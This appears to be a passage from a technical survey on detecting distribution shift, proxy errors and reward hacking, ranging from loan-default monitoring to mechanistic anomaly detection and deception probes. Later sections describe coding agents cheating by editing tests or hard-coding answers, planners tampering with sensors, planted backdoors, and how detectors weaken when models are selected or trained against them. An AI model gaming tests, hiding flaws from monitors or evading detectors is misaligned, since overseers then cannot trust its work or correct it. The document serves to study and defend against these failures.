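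| Group | Share of applicants | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 7.5% |

The overall error rate is 18% before and after the change, so monitoring the total loss would miss it. A retrained model would predict default for group A and reduce the error rate to 14%. Tracking each group separately would reveal the change, but only if someone had chosen the right groups. A more general check is to train a second model on recent labels and compare it with the original on other recent cases, but this requires enough labels for both training and comparison.

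Even a large rise in loss doesn't prove that the rule has changed. In an example from the proofs by Hinder and colleagues, each input is a pair of numbers, and the label is positive when both have the same sign. In the training data the first number is always negative, so a classifier limited to a straight boundary learns to answer "positive" whenever the second number is negative. It makes no errors. If the first number is always positive in later data, the same classifier is wrong every time, although the rule hasn't changed. A novelty detector would easily detect this covariate shift. More flexible models, such as decision trees, could learn a single rule that fits both periods.

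A later paper by the same group, *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), reaches the stronger conclusion that no detector can recognise every change in P(y|x), however much labelled data it has. With enough data, some detectors can recognise any change in the inputs, whatever their distribution. An intuitive explanation is that detailed inputs rarely repeat, so a detector has to compare the labels of similar inputs. Without assumptions about how quickly the correct label varies between similar inputs, it can't tell whether different labels mean that the rule has changed or that the same rule gives those inputs different labels.

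This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas, because their test only estimates the average loss of one particular model. That estimate is usually enough for a bank that wants to know whether its model is doing harm, but finding out why the loss rose takes further work.

### Making a few labels go further

A detector can save labels by requesting them only when something looks suspicious. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) does this with two layers. The first needs no labels and monitors either the classifier's uncertainty or the distribution of each input feature. When it raises an alarm, the second layer requests labels from around that time and uses them to confirm or reject the change.

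On seven of eight artificial datasets, the version based on uncertainty requested labels for 13% to 35% of the test data. Its alarms were more precise than those of DDM, a popular error monitor that had every label. In the eighth dataset, 4CR, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Both versions requested no labels there and missed every change, while three error monitors with all the labels found most of them. The second layer could have confirmed the changes, but the first layer never triggered it. Any scheme that uses a novelty score to choose when to request labels is likewise unable to detect changes that leave P(x) the same.

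CDSeer, a detector by Pham and colleagues, collects labels whether or not the inputs look different. It sorts the most recent cases into clusters of similar inputs, and experts label a sample drawn from the clusters, at most about 1% of the cases. CDSeer spreads those labels to neighbouring cases and uses them to train an "inspector" model. An error monitor then counts how often the inspector and the deployed model disagree. Because the inspector is trained on new labels, this disagreement can reveal pure concept shift, which disagreement between frozen models can't.

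On a private Ericsson dataset, Pham and colleagues report 57.1% better precision than an earlier method that also used some labels, while using 99% fewer labels. Spreading labels to neighbouring cases works best where neighbours nearly always have the same correct answer, so it suits loans less well. If the default rate in a cluster rises from 4% to 10% and the bank labels five of its cases, there is a 59% chance that none of the five is a default and the method treats the whole cluster as safe.

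A third approach adds machine-made labels and corrects them with real ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas in this way. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = M + (T − M′)

M is the deployed model's error rate on many unlabelled cases, judged by machine-made labels. On a small set of cases with true labels, T is the model's real error rate and M′ is its error rate judged by machine-made labels. Suppose M is 6% on 10,000 new cases, and on 400 cases that experts have checked, T is 15% and M′ is 7%. The estimated real error rate on the new cases is then M + (T − M′) = 6 + (15 − 7) = 14%.

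The correction removes the labelling model's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is. A more accurate model makes the estimate less noisy and can trigger the alarm sooner. But if neither the inputs nor the labelling model has changed, M and M′ have the same expected values as before. All the evidence that the rule has changed then comes from T, so true labels are still needed even with ten million unlabelled cases.

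### Outcomes that arrive late

When final outcomes take a long time, a monitor can use early ones. Sanderink's stock-ranking monitor, for example, used returns five days into a 20-day period. Early outcomes can mislead, though, because bad outcomes are often known before good ones. A bank learns of a default when it happens, but it can't count a three-year loan as repaid until the third year is over. A default rate calculated only from loans with known outcomes would therefore start at 100%.

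The bank should instead compare loans of the same age. If defaults are spread evenly over three years, about 1.3% of loans default in the first year under the old lifetime rate of 4%, and about 3.3% under the new rate of 10%. Among 300 loans, the expected number of first-year defaults is 4 before the recession and 10 during it, the same as for 100 loans followed for all three years. The bank can therefore make the same comparison two years sooner by tracking three times as many loans.

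This works only if the timing of defaults stays the same. If the bank gives struggling borrowers a payment holiday in the first year, early defaults may fall while lifetime defaults rise, and the monitor would show an improvement. An early outcome is a proxy for the final one, so the bank should keep comparing the two as loans reach the end of their term.

### Where to look for confident errors

Active learning tries to use fewer labels by choosing the cases a model would learn most from, often those it is most uncertain about. This can improve a model efficiently, but when the novelty score is the model's uncertainty, active learning doesn't select the familiar-looking errors.

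The evidence from reward models is also discouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which answers people should compare. The resulting reward models were no better than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. The study is old, and a better estimate of uncertainty might help. In their own 2026 preprint, Afrin and Shihab chose training comparisons by disagreement between judges, but their pilot, with only three training runs per method, neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out.

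People can search for errors that a model makes confidently. In 2015, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described *Beat the Machine*, a system that pays people to find cases a classifier gets wrong. The reward grows with the size of the classifier's error, so people earn more for finding a confident mistake than an uncertain one. Participants found more errors than standard sampling methods did, and many more confident errors. The errors also tended to form coherent groups that the classifier had missed entirely, rather than isolated cases.

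Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated part of the search in their 2017 paper *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Their method groups cases by their features and the model's confidence, then asks a person for labels one at a time. It requests more labels from groups that have already produced errors but continues to sample the others.

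Most of the saving from auditing by group comes after the first error is found. Suppose 2% of confident predictions are wrong and all the errors are in one of ten equally large groups, so that group's error rate is 20%. Checking 14 predictions in every group would give a 95% chance of finding an error, but that takes 140 checks, hardly fewer than the 149 a random audit would need for the same chance. Once the auditor knows which group contains the errors, finding each further error takes an average of 5 checks instead of 50.

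Such searches don't measure how common errors are, because people look where they expect to find them. If participants find 50 confident errors, the rate could be 0.1% or 5%. A random audit can estimate the rate, and the search can find enough examples to show what is going wrong.

### When the audit shares the proxy's flaw

All these methods depend on correct labels. If the bank audits its approvals against first-year repayment, a loan that fails in the second year passes the audit for the same reason it passed the model. If the auditor recognises only a share s of exploits, the rate in the audit formula becomes p × s, and when s is zero the audit finds nothing, however many cases it checks. The sequential test would also raise no alarm, and its guarantee would still formally hold, because the error rate measured against those labels hasn't risen.

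A second source of truth can reveal the flaw if it fails in different ways from the first, unlike judges that share an error. Two independent sources can also give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose human reviewers flag 30 exploits in a set of programs, hidden tests flag 40, and 12 are on both lists. The reviewers found 12 of the tests' 40, or 30%. If the sources are independent, the reviewers also found about 30% of all the exploits, so the total is about 100. Together the two sources found 58, so both missed about 42.

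This estimate is too low when some exploits are invisible to both sources. Suppose 50 of the 100 exploits are invisible to both, and the sources' misses are independent among the other 50. The expected overlap between lists of 30 and 40 is then 24 instead of 12. The estimate becomes 30 × 40/24 = 50, which leaves out the 50 invisible exploits.

Good second sources are also hard to get for language models. A second source with different errors is useful only if both sources also track the truth. Judges' scores alone can't identify an error that all the judges share, so Afrin and Shihab use outside measures of quality. They compared two learned measures from different model families. The rank correlation between the two was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them can't have been a good guide to quality on those prompts.

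They then tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on how far a panel of judges could overrate an answer to a GSM8K problem. They used two measures, an exact check of the final answer and a reward model. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the guarantee useless. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would require around 100,000 pairs.

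A bank needs far fewer cases if it only wants to check whether its labels have a serious flaw. It could pick 149 loans at random from those with a good first-year record and follow them to the end. If at least 2% of such loans fail later, the bank has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It can run this check today on loans that began three years ago, because their histories are complete, but the result will describe the borrowers and lending rules of that time.

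## Detection with signals other than labels

Labels are often slow and expensive to obtain, so engineers also look for warning signs that don't depend on them. Such a sign can reveal a bad case only if something in the system differs between the good case and the bad one, such as the recorded input, a reading from an added sensor or a model's internal computation. If two applicants submit identical forms and only one has a secure job, no calculation on the forms can tell them apart, but a call to their employers might.

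The total-variation proof also covers a frozen classifier's internal values, but those values can make two ordinary-looking inputs easier to tell apart if the classifier processes them differently. When a model writes a program, its activations (the numbers it computes while writing) may also reflect things that the finished program doesn't show, such as whether the model copied the answers from a test file.

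### Changes in how a model uses its features

Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) adapt adversarial validation by training the classifier to tell old data from new using Shapley values instead of the raw inputs.

Monitoring Shapley values can reveal changes that a check of one feature at a time would miss. In one experiment, two features kept their individual distributions but the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests found no significant change in either feature, but the p-values for the Shapley values were below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A direct test of the correlation between the input features would also have found the change, because a correlation of 0.2 in a sample of that size is about 45 standard errors from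 zero.

The method also ignores changes in features that the model doesn't use, which reduces false alarms. However, it will miss these changes even if the features start to affect the outcome. For example, if a bank's model doesn't use an applicant's industry and a slump in construction makes builders more likely to default, the method won't respond to a rise in applications from builders.

Under pure concept shift the test fails completely. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature i is

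aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where aᵢ is the model's coefficient and μᵢ is the feature's average in the training data. Suppose the model adds 2 percentage points of default risk for every $10,000 of debt above average. An applicant with $30,000 more debt than average gets a contribution of 6 points. If the recession doubles the real effect of debt, the contribution is still 6 points, because the formula contains no new labels. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't overcome the known impossibility results.

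An optimizer can evade the test on single cases by choosing ordinary feature values. For example, if a coached applicant has moved debt to a relative's card, the debt they report contributes the same amount to the model's output as it would for anyone else who reports that figure.

### Adding a measurement

A new measurement can turn an unrecorded variable into an ordinary input. In the earlier loan example, applicants with secure jobs default at a rate of 2% and the rest at 20%, and layoffs reduce the share with secure jobs from 90% to 50%. If the bank started recording job security from payroll data, it could set an alarm to go off when fewer than 80 applicants in a batch of 100 have secure jobs. The alarm would go off for fewer than 1 in 1,000 batches before the layoffs and for almost every batch after them.

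An inaccurate sensor solves only part of the problem. If the payroll data are wrong for 20% of applicants in each group, the share recorded as secure falls from 74% to 50%, which is still easy to detect. But the default rate among those recorded as secure rises from 2.5% to 5.6%, so some concept shift remains. The sensor would also miss a rise in defaults among people who kept secure jobs. Engineers need to know which variable matters, and that can differ from place to place, as the census example showed.

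Several related measurements can help distinguish a faulty reading from a real change. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) models a faulty reading as a change to the recorded value alone, and a real change as one that can also affect the variables that depend on it. If the bank's payroll feed breaks, recorded wages fall to zero but the applicant's spending continues as usual. If the applicant has lost a job, spending will probably fall too.

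The same kind of check might expose the coached applicant, whose recorded debt has fallen but who still sends the relative money every month. But a broker who learns of the check can tell applicants to repay the relative in cash.

For coding agents, it is also useful to log which files the agent changes. The log would record edits to the tests or scoring code, but it would not reveal that a program stores the expected answers, because writing such a program does not require editing the test files.

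In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which both kinds of cheating were easy. They measured cheating by checking for edited test files, running held-out tests and using a language model as a judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests added very little. Reading the code may therefore be enough to detect cheating that is visible in it.

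Sensors become less reliable when the optimizer can affect them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a planner that chooses actions that a model predicts will produce camera images that look good to people. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras. Adding cameras makes tampering harder but doesn't rule it out, especially if the planner can predict what every camera will show.

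### Changing the style while keeping the content

A perturbation test checks the proxy directly. Engineers change a surface feature of an answer, such as its length or format, keep the content the same and score both versions with the proxy. If the change makes the answer no better or worse, any difference in score is an error in the proxy. The test doesn't require a label for how good the answer is, only the assumption that the two versions are equally good.

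Akter, Shihab and Sharma apply the idea in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026). According to Afrin and Shihab, the tests use controlled changes to separate how much a score responds to exploitable features from improvements in content.

Suppose a reward model scores an unoptimized answer 4.0 and an optimized answer, written as a list, 6.0. The engineers rewrite the list as prose with the same content, and its score falls to 4.9. Format then accounts for 1.1 points of the 2-point gain. The other 0.9 may come from better content or from a flaw that nobody has tested for.

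*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The detectors missed about one hack in five, and about one alarm in five was false. These figures come from six detectors, none of which is a perturbation test. Two compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which a deployed system usually can't measure. Another flags unusual sequences of actions, so it is itself a novelty detector.

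A perturbation test would probably have caught the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in every reward model of an ensemble. The test doesn't rely on disagreement between the models, so it can detect an error that they all share as easily as an error in one. It is less suited to their summaries with missing numbers, because putting a number back changes the content, and someone would have to check the source to know whether the new version is better.

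The method's main weakness is that engineers must choose the features in advance. They also need equivalent rewrites. A language model that shortens an answer may drop an important caveat, and a list of cooking steps may be more useful than the same steps in a paragraph. In both cases the proxy's score should change. The test also cannot reveal pure concept shift, because a fixed proxy gives both versions the same scores as before the shift.

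Even if developers penalize a reward model's sensitivity to length and format, an optimizer can still exploit features they haven't tested, such as a confident tone. Similarly, in earlier experiments, correcting for length failed to stop overoptimization. Shihab and colleagues cut reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled scenarios, but they cite adversarial adaptation as one reason this is harder in practice.

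### Whether a good score has the usual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to recognise cases in which a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. The aim is to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which a robber only makes it appear to stay. The method has four steps:

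- Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe.
- Explain, in terms of the model's weights and the inputs, why the model predicts a diamond in those cases.
- When the model makes the same prediction for a new input, check whether that explanation still accounts for it.
- If it doesn't, treat the case as an anomaly and investigate.

The image of a diamond normally stays the same between two video frames because the diamond's atoms stay in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between the frames, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The prediction is identical, but the usual explanation no longer applies.

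The same approach can work for any number a model produces. Suppose trusted answers have an average reward of 2 and a new answer gets 8. If the usual causes of high rewards account for only 1.5 of the 6 extra points, something else must account for the other 4.5. Christiano notes that a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous input, or normally on an outlier. In principle, the method could therefore detect some familiar-looking errors.

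It is uncertain whether this approach can work in practice. Christiano wrote that researchers had no adequate definition of an explanation, and that there was a good chance finding the explanations would be impossible.

Another difficulty is that the usual cause of a high score may be a flaw. If a reward model has always given extra points for length, an overlong answer gets its high score for the usual reason. The bank's model also uses the same computation to approve sound loans and a loan that will fail in its second year. The method therefore needs trusted cases that score high for the right reason, and a check precise enough to detect when that reason is absent.

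### Tests of mechanistic detectors

Most experiments replace the full explanation with something easier to compute, such as a comparison between a new case's activations and those of trusted cases. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing such substitutes. One contains short programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements indicate whether the diamond is still there, but a program can overwrite the measuring functions so that all three indicate a diamond after it has gone.

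The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements. The detectors had labels only for trusted cases, in which the measurements were always right. Among the other cases where the measurements indicated success, the detectors had to separate real successes from fakes.

One technique learnt from cases with contradictory measurements, which suggest that someone tampered with only some of the measurements. It beat simple baselines on three of the datasets. Three other techniques also beat the baselines on the diamond programs, though the paper's text and summary table differ on how close these techniques came to a detector trained on the true answers.

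No technique did well on the dataset closest to ordinary practice, which involves judging whether a program is correct. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, but it still passes both tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. None of the programs in this dataset contains a failed attempt at tampering that leaves strong evidence. A skilled optimizer could create the same difficulty by altering every measurement consistently, which would leave few contradictions to learn from.

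Those models are now old, but later results are also mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". The detectors learnt what was normal from easy questions with Alice in the prompt, and were then tested on whether they could recognise when a model was answering hard questions as Bob.

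One detector, which also had access to unlabelled test cases, averaged an AUROC of 0.936 with Mistral 7B but only 0.791 with Llama 3.1 8B. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, these AUROCs correspond to miss rates of about 31% and 69% at the usual threshold. On topics other than arithmetic, every average for Llama was below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

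Some of the apparent success in earlier tests was probably ordinary novelty detection. The original data used only the names Alice and Bob, and Bob never appeared in the detectors' training data. When the researchers gave each character a range of names, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance did much worse on many tasks.

The detector with an AUROC of 0.791 on Llama scored slightly higher, 0.806, on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. It was therefore detecting how the model answered rather than whether the answer was wrong. This helps detect when a model has switched to an unreliable method, but it causes false alarms for someone who only wants to catch errors.

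*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that mechanistic methods did not consistently outperform baselines that used only activations. Methods that assessed whole batches did better than those that judged one case at a time. Like other batch tests, these batch methods help show that something has changed, but not necessarily which output to reject.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the strongest recent result. Its method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the loss changes on trusted cases and on the new case. The loss on the new case is calculated against the model's own prediction, so no label is needed. If the model processes two cases in a similar way, their losses tend to rise and fall together, so a low correlation with the trusted cases suggests that the model is processing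 the new case in an unusual way.

They tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger. On image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a measure of defence effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, even on models that someone had altered to defeat activation-based detectors. That result alone doesn't show how well the method would withstand an attacker who targeted it specifically.

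Keenan and colleagues argue that the method succeeds because a well-hidden backdoor depends on weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour. Many proxy errors don't fit that description. A reward model's preference for long answers also affects its scores on ordinary answers, so its losses on long exploits and on trusted answers may well rise and fall together. The result is good evidence that the method can detect planted backdoors, but much weaker evidence that it can detect proxy exploitation.

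Probes trained to recognise deception have a related limit. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), they had a detection rate of 96% to 100% on a model that concealed its aims, in both architectures tested, but missed the "fanatic" of the title. A deception probe relies on an internal difference between honesty and dishonesty, and a model that is sincerely wrong, like the fanatic, may not have one. Such a probe may also miss a reward model that overrates long answers, because that model isn't concealing anything.

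### Optimizing against the detector

Developers also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, although researchers dispute how reliably that reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. Each of these signals weakens when developers select or train models to avoid alarms. Keenan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers can craft inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while keeping a model's activations normal.

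The best-of-100 example, in which 1% of ordinary answers are flawed, shows how selection alone can weaken a detector. Suppose a new detector recognises 80% of the flawed answers, and the system discards them before choosing the highest-scoring answer that remains. The chance of returning a flawed answer falls from 63% to 18%, but with 1,000 candidates it rises to 86%, even with the detector in use. The detector would flag none of the flawed answers that get through, because the system has already discarded all the ones the detector can recognise.

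Training a model against a detector can make the flaws that the detector misses more common in the model's answers. Developers can reduce this risk by reserving one detector for monitoring and never using it to train the model or select its answers. But if they retrain whenever the reserved detector raises an alarm, they are still selecting for models that it passes. Suppose every newly trained model exploits its reward, and the detector passes 20% of such models. If its errors are independent across models, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts will pass.
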